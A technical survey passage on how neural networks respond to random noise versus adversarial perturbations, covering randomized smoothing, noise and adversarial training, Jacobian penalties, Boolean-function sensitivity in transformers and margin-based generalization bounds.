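Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use performance in noise to obtain a worst-case guarantee by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often when the input has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. If the original chooses that class with a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

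$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. For noise of 0.25 and a class probability of 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, so the guaranteed radius is 0.58.

This is the same formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a flat boundary, but here it holds for any classifier. When the input moves slightly, the noise around its new position still largely overlaps the noise around the old one, so the class probability can't change abruptly. Whatever the original classifier is, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/s$. This quantity is at least $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ at the input and must fall to zero before the prediction can change, so the input must move a distance of at least $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With a flat boundary, the quantity falls at a rate of exactly $1/s$ along the shortest path to the boundary, so $p$ alone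 can't justify a larger radius.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. Suppose the original classifier is wrong at an image and everywhere within 0.1 of it, and right everywhere else. In thousands of dimensions, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 almost never produces a point within 0.1 of the image. The smoothed classifier is therefore right at the image and has a large guaranteed radius, even though the original is wrong there without any attack.

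Lowering the noise level $s$ toward zero turns the smoothed classifier into the original one and shrinks the guaranteed radius to zero. Raising it allows a larger radius but also hides more of the image's content. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, a smoothed ResNet-50 with $s=0.25$ was 67% accurate, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.5. With $s=1$, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of images were certified to a radius of 3.

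Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from random draws. The number of draws limits the radius they can certify. At 99.9% confidence, if every draw gives the same class, the certified radius is about $3.2s$ with 10,000 draws, $3.8s$ with 100,000, and still only $4.3s$ with a million.

More recent systems often remove the noise before they classify the image. In the ImageNet tests of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), a diffusion model with 552 million parameters removes the noise for a classifier with 305 million parameters. Certification takes 10,000 noise samples per image. The paper argues that no single noise level performs well at both small and large radii.

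*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method it tested. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a radius that limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input, and reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3. These figures aren't comparable with Euclidean ones, because a total change of 3 spread evenly over all 3,072 input values has a Euclidean length of 0.054. The method also calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

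### Sensor noise, rare failures and opponents

For sensor noise, the mean failure probability over inputs is usually the most relevant measure, provided that the test noise resembles the sensor's. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses diseases from scans, where the noise varies between hospitals. If no attack can fool one network on 80% of scans, but ordinary noise often fools it on the other 20%, then another network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall would be preferable, even if attacks succeed on many more scans. The share of scans whose failure probability is within a set tolerance is also useful, because it shows whether the errors are concentrated on a few patients.

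Rare failures matter when a system makes many predictions. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces a million frames in about nine hours, so even a failure probability of one in a million per frame may be too high for a car. Neither mean accuracy nor a few thousand random draws would reveal such failures. Multi-level splitting can estimate their probability, but the estimate depends on the noise distribution the engineers specify, including its rarest values. A $q$-norm also gives rare errors more weight, but it doesn't provide a probability to compare with an acceptable level of risk.

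An opponent can choose perturbations that are unlikely under random noise, so a low failure probability under noise offers little protection. If an attack succeeds, the adversarial distance is at most the length of its perturbation. Randomized smoothing guarantees a minimum distance if the smoothed classifier is the system in use. Even then, an opponent may be able to disrupt the system by making it abstain. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstains when the random draws don't clearly favour one class, and they note that a perturbation slightly shorter than the guaranteed radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program often abstains.

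## What happens to one when training reduces the other

Engineers can test how closely average-case and worst-case sensitivity are linked by training a network on noise and then attacking it, or by training it on attacks and then adding noise. Training on attacks, called adversarial training, usually reduces both kinds of sensitivity. Training on noise reduces sensitivity to noise, but it only helps noticeably against attacks when the noise is strong. Most of this difference comes from the loss functions used in the two kinds of training.

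### The penalties inside the two losses

Take a network with one output $f(x)$, a label $y$ and the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output and $H$ its Hessian. If every input value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+\delta)-y)^2 \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + s^2\|g\|^2 + s^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

The last term is zero inside a linear region of a piecewise-linear network. In a smooth network it averages to zero once the output at each input equals the average label there, because positive and negative errors then cancel. This leaves $s^2\|g\|^2$, a penalty on the squared slope. With several outputs, the penalties add up to $s^2\|J\|_F^2$. For squared loss and weak noise, training with noise is therefore approximately ordinary training with a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm, a result Christopher Bishop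 published in 1995.

An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean length $e$ changes the output by up to $e\|g\|$ if the slope stays constant. The highest loss is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le e}(f(x+\delta)-y)^2 = (f(x)-y)^2 + 2e\,|f(x)-y|\,\|g\| + e^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Noise of the same total length has $s^2 = e^2/d$, so its penalty is $e^2\|g\|^2/d$. This is $d$ times smaller than the last term of the adversarial loss, and $d$ is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The middle term has no counterpart in noise training. If a CIFAR-10 model has an error of 0.1 and a slope of 1, and the perturbation length is 0.5, the loss is 0.01 without a perturbation, 0.01008 with noise and 0.36 under attack.

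With one output, both methods penalize the same slope and differ only in how strongly they penalize it. For noise training to match the penalty on the squared slope, the noise would need a standard deviation of $e$ on every input value, which would make it 55 times as long as the attack. For an attack of length 0.5, the noise would have a length of about 28, roughly that of a CIFAR-10 image.

For other losses, adversarial training adds approximately $e$ times the length of the loss gradient. Roth and colleagues showed that if the attack targets all the scores instead of the loss, adversarial training penalizes an operator norm of the Jacobian.

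In classification, the loss is close to zero once the margin is much larger than any reduction the training perturbations can cause. Noise changes the margin by about $s\|g\|$. If the margin is five times that, fewer than one noisy copy in a million crosses a flat boundary, so further noise training barely changes the weights. An attack of the same length as the noise can still reduce the margin by 55 times $s\|g\|$. We should therefore expect noise training to prevent most errors under noise but not those under attacks of similar size, and adversarial training to reduce both kinds of error.

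### Noise and attacks in PRBench

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods in PRBench, using 229 models, seven data sets and ten architectures. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The test noise changes each input value by a uniformly random amount up to a given radius. The middle columns give the share of correct predictions that stay correct under this noise.

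| Training | Accuracy without noise | Kept at radius 0.03 | Kept at radius 0.08 | Kept at radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 96.22% | 85.32% | not reported |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

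Training on uniform noise prevented about 63% of the errors that noise of radius 0.03 caused in the ordinary network, but AutoAttack still reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to zero. Across all the data sets and architectures, models trained on noise had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack.

Uniform noise of radius 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017 on each value. If the slopes follow a bell curve across the pixels, an attack with the same limit moves the margin about 77 times as far as typical noise does. A network can therefore make its errors in this noise extremely rare with a margin five times the standard deviation of the noise's effect on it, but it needs a margin about 77 times that standard deviation to withstand the attack.

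If adversarial training leaves an image whose label no permitted attack can change, that image is also safe from all random noise within the same limit, because the attacker could have chosen any of that noise. If the decision boundary is flat, the image can withstand much larger noise too. For example, a margin of 77 standard deviations at radius 0.03 is still about 19 at radius 0.12.

Some training methods make one attack less successful without making the network robust. A network trained on the most damaging fraction of random noise samples kept 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, but a Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Gradient masking would explain this difference.

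### Including the images that were already wrong

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally makes networks robust to noise as well. They cautiously suggest that separate methods for noise may be largely unnecessary in practice. However, their survival rates exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training produces many more of these. Multiplying each survival rate by the accuracy without noise gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise.

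| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

At radius 0.03, the adversarially trained network is the worst of the four, 9 percentage points below even the ordinary network. At radius 0.12, it is about as good as the network trained on Gaussian noise. These figures slightly understate accuracy in noise, because noise occasionally corrects a wrong prediction, but that is unlikely to change the comparison at the smallest radius.

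The loss of accuracy depends on the version of adversarial training. Across the six versions in the benchmark, accuracy without noise ranged from 73.98% to 87.55%, while accuracy under AutoAttack ranged only from 44.77% to 49.05%. The most accurate version searches for the perturbation that changes the class probabilities most, then trains on the correct label. By the same calculation, it classifies 82.9% of images correctly at radius 0.12. Adversarial training can therefore be the better choice even for strong noise, but not for weak noise when most images are clean enough to classify. It also took 22 to 36 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 3 seconds for training on uniform noise.

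### Stronger training noise

Two other experiments seem to disagree about whether noise training protects against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that noise training increased the average distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy and had little effect on the share of images open to attack. The experiments used different noise levels and measured different things.

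If the decision boundary is flat, Gaussian noise causes errors 1% of the time when the input is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. A network trained to make few errors in noise needs to keep inputs about that far from the boundary, so this distance is a rough estimate of how much protection the training gives against worst-case perturbations.

| Experiment | Standard deviation of the training noise | Distance for 1% errors | Test for attacks |
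|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, uniform noise | 0.017 | 0.04 | AutoAttack with a limit on each value |
| Ford and colleagues | Varies between 0 and 0.4 | Up to 0.93 | Nearest error within a Euclidean distance of 1 |
| Sutton and colleagues | 0.06, 0.29 or 0.58 | 0.13, 0.67 or 1.34 | Any error along one direction within a length of 5 |

The uniform noise in PRBench requires a distance of only about 0.04. An attack that changes every value by 0.03 can move the image about 1.3 towards the boundary, again assuming bell-curve slopes. Ford and colleagues used noise up to 23 times stronger and searched for errors at distances where it could matter. Their result is therefore compatible with the zeros in PRBench.

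Training that targets one kind of sensitivity usually reduces the other too, but by less. Ford and colleagues tested noise training and adversarial training, and found that both raised the noise level that causes 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had a greater effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had a greater effect on the distance. If the decision boundaries had been perfectly flat, both quantities would have risen by the same factor.

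Sutton and colleagues repeated their two-class CIFAR-10 experiment with uniform noise added to every training image. The following figures are averages of their test results over the nine class pairs they report.

| Radius of training noise | Test accuracy | Correctly classified images open to attack | Mean length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
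| 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The share of images open to attack hardly changed, but this is a poor test of whether noise training helped, because an attack counted as successful if it found an error with a perturbation of any length up to 5. If training moved the boundary from 0.5 away from every image to 2 away, the share could stay the same. Even under the strongest training noise, a 1% error rate requires a distance of only about 1.34, well below the limit of 5.

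The attack lengths are also difficult to interpret. They rose with the noise level among the networks trained on noise, but Sutton and colleagues point out that this could be a selection effect. The experiment attacked only correctly classified images, and the less accurate networks misclassified more of the images near the boundary, so fewer of those were attacked. The drop from 0.91 to 0.51 under weak noise is harder to explain. Noise training may have straightened the boundary enough for the attack's single gradient direction to work better, which would shorten the attacks even if the boundary had not moved closer. Stronger attacks on the same networks could show whether it had.

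The effect varied by class pair. With the strongest noise, the share of images open to attack fell from 78% to 62% for ships and trucks, but rose from 86% to 99% for cars and birds. Accuracy for ships and trucks also fell, from 96% to 75%. Noise of about the same length drawn from a ball gave similar results.

Part of the accuracy loss probably comes from how Sutton and colleagues added the noise. Their networks were trained on practically no clean images. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, starting from zero, so their training data also included nearly clean images. On ImageNet, training with noise levels up to 0.4 reduced accuracy on clean images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. ImageNet's larger images may also have helped, because a network can average noise over more pixels.

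Training with noise and adversarial training both reduce sensitivity more on the training images than on new ones. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network in PRBench was 25 percentage points more accurate on the training images than on the test images. Averages over the training set would therefore substantially understate the network's sensitivity on new images.

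### When less sensitivity to attacks means more to noise

The adversarially trained MNIST classifier that compares each pixel with a threshold is an exception to the usual pattern. Ford and colleagues found that it lost accuracy in Gaussian noise and lost even more in pepper noise, which turns random pixels black. With a pepper noise probability of 0.2, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

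When pixels are thresholded, any change that crosses the threshold flips a pixel fully between black and white. With a threshold of 0.5, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 turns a black pixel (brightness 0) white about 5% of the time, which creates more than 30 false white pixels in an image of 784 mostly black ones. An attack limited to changes of less than 0.5 per pixel can't create any. Adversarial training reliably reduces errors from noise only when the noise stays within the attack limit or the decision boundary stays fairly flat beyond it.

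Reducing a network's slopes can make it do worse on other kinds of image changes. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Four of their results follow.

| Training | Shot noise, average accuracy | Fog, highest severity | Reduced contrast, highest severity | All corruptions, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 76.6% | 85.7% | 76.3% |
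| Adversarial | 82.8% | 44.2% | 55.3% | 80.9% |
| Gaussian noise up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 38.0% | 19.4% | 81.2% |
| Gaussian noise up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 74.7% |

Shot noise is random variation that depends on brightness. Both training methods helped against it, and noise training helped more. But both made the networks much worse in fog and at low contrast. Both conditions shrink the brightness differences between an object and its background, perhaps to a size that training has made the network insensitive to. Average sensitivity therefore depends on which perturbations are averaged. Stronger noise training improved performance on some corruptions but reduced overall average performance below that of ordinary training.

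Testing in noise can also reveal that a defence against attacks does not work. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that modify the image before classification, for example by compressing it or reducing the number of brightness levels. All of them relied on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A real increase in adversarial distance would normally have improved it. However, the PRBench results show that accuracy in noise can improve greatly even when accuracy under attack is zero, so an improvement in noise does not show that a defence works.

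### Penalizing the Frobenius norm directly

In noise training, a stronger slope penalty requires stronger noise, which hides the content of the image. Adding $\lambda\|J\|_F^2$ to the loss at clean images avoids this trade-off, because engineers can increase $\lambda$ without adding noise.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, made this penalty cheap to compute. For a network with $K$ outputs and a random vector $v$ of length 1 in the output space,

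$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^{\top}J\|^2 .$$

Computing $v^{\top}J$ takes one backward pass, whereas computing the norm exactly takes $K$ passes. One random vector per image was enough in the experiments, because the errors largely cancel over a batch.

| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Frobenius norm on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| MNIST | Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
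| MNIST | Frobenius penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | No penalty | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frobenius penalty | 75.4% | 4.0 |

These networks output ten scores, so the Frobenius norm is between 1 and $\sqrt{10}$ times the spectral norm. On CIFAR-10, the average spectral norm was therefore at least 36 without the penalty and at most 4 with it. Penalizing the average-case norm reduced the worst-case norm at least ninefold.

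Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, derive a direct link to adversarial training. Suppose that changing the scores by a Euclidean length of 1 can change the loss by at most $b$. For the cross-entropy loss, $b$ is at most $\sqrt2$. In the linear approximation, an attack of length $e$ then raises the loss by at most

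$$e\,b\,\|J\|_F \;\le\; \frac e2 + \frac e2\,b^2\|J\|_F^2 .$$

The inequality holds because a number is never larger than half the sum of 1 and its square. Training with a Frobenius penalty therefore lowers an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss. The bound can be loose, since it includes $e/2$ even if the network is completely flat. If the attack can change each input value by up to $\varepsilon$, the corresponding penalty applies to the sum of the absolute entries of $J$. Wu and Li make the strength of both penalties adjustable because the full bounds may penalize slopes too heavily.

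On MNIST, the network with the Frobenius penalty withstood both white noise and gradient attacks better than networks with weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On ImageNet, the penalty made a ResNet-18 more resistant to attacks but did not visibly improve its resistance to white noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network already tolerated noise well without the penalty.

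The size of the perturbation may also matter. On ImageNet, noise typically has to be hundreds of times as large as an attack to change a prediction. The penalty limits slopes only at the training images, and noise that large may move an image far beyond the region where the slopes remain small. Measuring the slopes at increasing distances from the images could test this explanation.

### Whether the choice of norm matters

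A Frobenius penalty shrinks every singular value in proportion to its size, while a spectral penalty shrinks only the largest. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the squared Frobenius penalty reduces the first ten times as strongly as the second. When one singular value is much larger than the rest, the two penalties have nearly the same effect.

The difference can be greater if the penalty applies to individual layers, which often have hundreds of outputs. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalized the sum of the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices. In a fully connected network, this lowers the product bound on the steepest slope. For convolutional layers, they arranged the filter weights into a matrix and penalized its spectral norm. With 3 by 3 filters, the layer can amplify an input by up to three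 times this norm.

In a network trained without a penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, one weight matrix had a few singular values much larger than the rest. Weight decay, which penalizes the Frobenius norm of each layer, made the values smaller but kept the uneven pattern, and so did adversarial training. The spectral penalty made the values nearly equal. The choice of norm clearly affected this layer, but we can't tell from one matrix how large the effect was on the whole network.

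The effect on test accuracy depended on how many images the network processed in each training step.

| Network and data | Images per step | No penalty | Weight decay | Layer spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% |

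Yoshida and Miyato did not report accuracy under adversarial attack, so these results don't show whether the spectral penalty also reduced worst-case input sensitivity.

Johansson and colleagues compared penalties on the whole network's Jacobian with penalties on its layers. They used three datasets with ten classes each, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, the last of which contains handwritten Japanese characters.

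| Penalty | KMNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 96.61% | 91.10% |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 96.39% | 91.00% |
| Spectral norms of the layers | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Weight decay | 95.58% | 90.64% |
| None | 94.36% | 90.35% |

Switching the penalty between the two norms of the Jacobian changed accuracy by 0.22 percentage points on KMNIST and 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the spectral norm of the Jacobian with the spectral norms of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.89 and 0.44 points, respectively. For these small classifiers, the choice between penalizing the Jacobian and penalizing the layers affected accuracy more than the choice of Jacobian norm. This is unsurprising because the two norms bound each other closely when there are only ten outputs.

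The methods also performed similarly in white noise. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, the spectral penalty on the Jacobian was the most effective against two gradient-based attacks on KMNIST, but no method was best across all attacks and both data sets. The experiment therefore gives engineers little reason to base their choice of Jacobian penalty on whether they care more about noise or attacks, at least when the network has few outputs.

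Johansson and colleagues also measured how far each test image was from a change of class. On KMNIST, weight decay gave large distances but poor protection against attacks, which they took as evidence that larger decision regions don't guarantee robustness. However, they measured the distances by sampling random points on spheres around each image, which usually misses the nearest boundary in 784 dimensions. These distances therefore reflect tolerance to random perturbations more than adversarial distance. On this reading, weight decay made the KMNIST network tolerate large random changes but did not move the nearest errors far enough away to stop an attack.

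## What each measure says about the complexity of the learned function

Theorists often take low input sensitivity as a sign that a network has learned a simple function. Whether they are right depends on which sensitivity they measure and what they mean by "simple". Functions of a few bits are good first examples because a short calculation gives every quantity exactly.

### Functions of ten bits

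Let $f$ take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. Its sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all $2^n$ inputs, and the maximum sensitivity is its largest value at any input.

OR returns 1 if at least one bit is 1. With ten bits, the all-zero input has a sensitivity of 10, because every flip changes the output. Each of the ten inputs with a single 1 has a sensitivity of 1, and the other 1,013 inputs have a sensitivity of 0. The average is 20/1,024, or about 0.02, while the maximum is 10. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is even, changes with every flip at every input, so its average and maximum are both 10.

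| Function of ten bits | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Inputs where no flip matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.02 | 10 | 1,013 |
| AND of two chosen bits | 1 | 2 | 256 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | 2.46 | 6 | 562 |
| Parity | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both measures add up the effects of all the bits at each input, and differ only in whether they take the average or the maximum of these totals over inputs. OR has a low average because its sensitive input is rare, as in the bump example. For the first-bit function, sensitivity varies between bits rather than between inputs. A random flip changes its output only 10% of the time, but an attacker can always change it by flipping the first bit.

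The maximum sensitivity is related to the complexity of the exact function. Any function of bits can be written as a polynomial, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product. *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2019) proved that the degree and the maximum sensitivity are polynomially related, with the degree never more than the square of the maximum sensitivity. The average sensitivity reflects how simple a good approximation can be. For example, the OR of ten bits has degree 10, the highest possible, but a function that always returns 1 agrees with it on 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs.

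A function's average sensitivity is often low either because the function depends on few variables or because it nearly always returns the same value. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) found both causes in a Boolean model of the bacterium *E. coli*. A rare output value lowers the average but raises the maximum. If a value occurs on a fraction $\mu$ of the inputs, some input with that value has a sensitivity of at least $\log_2(1/\mu)$, according to a lemma in *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (2015). For example, OR on ten variables returns 0 on one of its 1,024 inputs, so its maximum sensitivity is at least 10.

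Neither measure indicates how long a function's description is. Parity has the highest possible value of both, but a two-state machine can compute it by reading one bit at a time.

### Average sensitivity and high-degree terms

The link between average sensitivity and approximation is easiest to see with the values 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, for both bits and outputs. Every function then has a unique expansion

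$$f(x) = \sum_P \lambda_P \prod_{i\in P} x_i ,$$

where $P$ runs over all sets of bits. The squared coefficients, called Fourier weights, add up to 1. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use the identity

$$\text{average sensitivity} = \sum_P |P|\,\lambda_P^2 ,$$

where $|P|$ is the number of bits in $P$, which is the degree of the term.

Flipping bit $i$ reverses the sign of exactly those terms that contain $x_i$, so the output changes by twice their sum. Different terms are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the mean squared change is four times the total weight of the terms that contain $x_i$. Whenever the output changes, it changes by 2, so the squared change is 4. The share of inputs at which flipping bit $i$ changes the output is therefore the total weight of the terms that contain $x_i$. Adding these shares over all the bits gives the average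 sensitivity, which counts each term's weight once for every bit in the term.

The average sensitivity is a weighted average of the degrees. If it equals $a$, the terms of degree $k$ or more have a total weight of at most $a/k$. For OR, the constant term has 99.6% of the weight and the product of all ten bits has about four millionths, whereas parity has all its weight on that product.

Low average sensitivity also limits the errors caused by noise. If noise flips each input bit independently with probability $p$, the probability that the output changes is at most $p$ times the average sensitivity, as Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Trapped by simplicity*. With 10 input bits and $p = 5\%$, the output of OR changes with probability at most 0.1%. For parity, the bound is 50% and the actual probability is about 33%.

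### Transformers and low-sensitivity functions

Several experiments suggest that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, favour functions with low average sensitivity. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared them with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence one item at a time. With large random weights, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs often computed more sensitive ones. With the usual initial weights, both had low sensitivity, but that of transformers was lower. When trained on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, both became more sensitive, but the transformers fitted all the labels with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

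Transformers learned the parity of four chosen bits out of 40 from 30,000 examples, even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. LSTMs fitted the training examples but did little better than chance on new ones. For the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs succeeded and transformers failed. The preference for low sensitivity is less clear on real text. In two collections of film reviews, transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

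Hahn and Rofin proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs, even tiny random changes to its weights typically change its outputs substantially. Such functions therefore occupy small, isolated regions of weight space, which may be hard to find by training. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 input-output pairs of a random ten-bit function. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, especially with few examples.

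More recent work suggests that the average is too coarse to predict what transformers can learn. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, counted the inputs where no flip matters. They studied idealised transformers that must separate the two outputs by a fixed margin. For $L$ layers of width $D$, random weights give, with probability 1, at least

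$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such inputs once the input length $N$ is large enough. The first-bit function has none, so almost no choice of weights computes it for arbitrarily long inputs. Majority has exponentially many, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, even though its average sensitivity grows as $\sqrt N$ while that of the first-bit function stays at 1.

The theorem has little bearing on short inputs. With four layers of width 257, the formula gives $N^{27}$, which is more than the total number of inputs until $N$ exceeds 200. In the experiments by Kövér and colleagues, transformers learned the first-bit function and majority at moderate lengths, but they failed to reproduce the sensitivities of parity.

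A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits but labels computed from the original strings. The transformers usually failed to learn random functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. The best predictor for noisy strings often has lower sensitivity than the true function. Low average sensitivity may therefore mean that the network has learned a simplified version of the task.

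Language models work with real numbers, so Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, replaced bit flips with the average absolute slope with respect to each token (a word or word fragment). In texts of 256 tokens, they found only 5 to 10 tokens that each had at least a tenth of the total influence on GPT-2, RoBERTa or Gemma. They contrast this with a limit of 1,024 from a theorem about functions with low average sensitivity, but the contrast is weaker than it looks, because no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. Still, these 5 to 10 tokens account for at least half of the influence.

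Haris and colleagues also propose measuring how similar the outputs stay when noise is applied to all the inputs at once. The resulting upper bound on high-degree weight was about a tenth of the bound from average sensitivity for RoBERTa, and about half for BERT. The noise-based measure can therefore show that a function is simple when the bound from average sensitivity is too loose to do so.

### The mean Jacobian norm and test accuracy

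For image classifiers, the best-known evidence linking average sensitivity to generalization comes from Novak and colleagues. They trained thousands of fully connected networks with 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, varying the activation function, optimizer, learning rate and initial weights. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian over the test images. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 of the networks classified every training image correctly, so differences in their test accuracy couldn't come from how well they fitted the training data.

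Networks with a lower mean norm tended to have higher test accuracy on all four image data sets. The number of parameters was a poor guide to complexity, since the most accurate CIFAR-10 network had about 10,000 times as many as the smallest one that fitted the training data. In paired comparisons, random labels and full-batch training raised the norm and worsened generalization, while shifting and mirroring the training images lowered the norm and improved generalization. The number of linear regions along a path near the data, which reflects how often the function bends, did not generally predict test accuracy.

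Novak and colleagues describe their measure as average-case sensitivity and distinguish it from work on adversarial examples. But with ten classes, it gives nearly the same information about an image as the steepest slope does, so the association is evidence about the average over test images but no evidence that random directions matter more than the worst direction. The association also comes from image classification, where small changes to the input should rarely alter the answer, and Novak and colleagues warn against extending it to tasks such as weather forecasting.

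### Margin bounds and products of spectral norms

Worst-case sensitivity enters the theory of generalization through margins. If a training image has a large margin and the margin changes slowly, the classifier should also be right on similar new images. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, turn this into a bound. Take two random samples from class $c$, each as large as the class's training set, and pair their members so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Let $V_c$ be the expected average distance between partners, and $L_c$ the Lipschitz constant of the margin. With probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

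$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \hat R_\gamma + \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\frac{L_c V_c}{\gamma}\right] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/q)}{2n}} ,$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. The middle term appears because the margin can differ between partners by at most $L_c$ times their distance. If $V_c$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 5, a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 makes this term 0.2. A constant of 4 makes it 8, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

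Because the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical to compute for large networks, theorists often use the product of the layers' spectral norms instead. In 2017, Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a well-known margin bound that contains this product and another factor that depends on the weights.

The looseness of the product is a problem even for comparing networks. If every layer has a spectral norm of 3, the product is 243 for five layers and 59,049 for ten, although both networks may have equally gentle slopes. Two networks can even compute the same function and have different products, so a large product is not evidence of a complicated function. For example, the earlier pair of layers that cancel each other has a product of 100, but replacing both with layers that leave the inputs unchanged gives the same function, with or without ReLU units in between, and a product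 of 1.

Chuang and colleagues tested such measures on eight collections of trained networks from a competition on predicting generalization. A measure scored higher if it carried more information about which networks generalized better, whatever their training settings. Dividing the margin by a complexity measure based on spectral norms lowered the score in six of the eight collections.

They also compared two estimates of the Lipschitz constant in their own measure: the product of spectral norms and the steepest slope of the margin at any sampled training image. They made 16 comparisons, using features from an early layer and then from a deeper one. The slope estimate scored higher in 13. With early features, it scored 26.8 on house numbers, while the product scored 1.2. The product did better on photographs of clothing with deep features, at 2.0 against 0.3.

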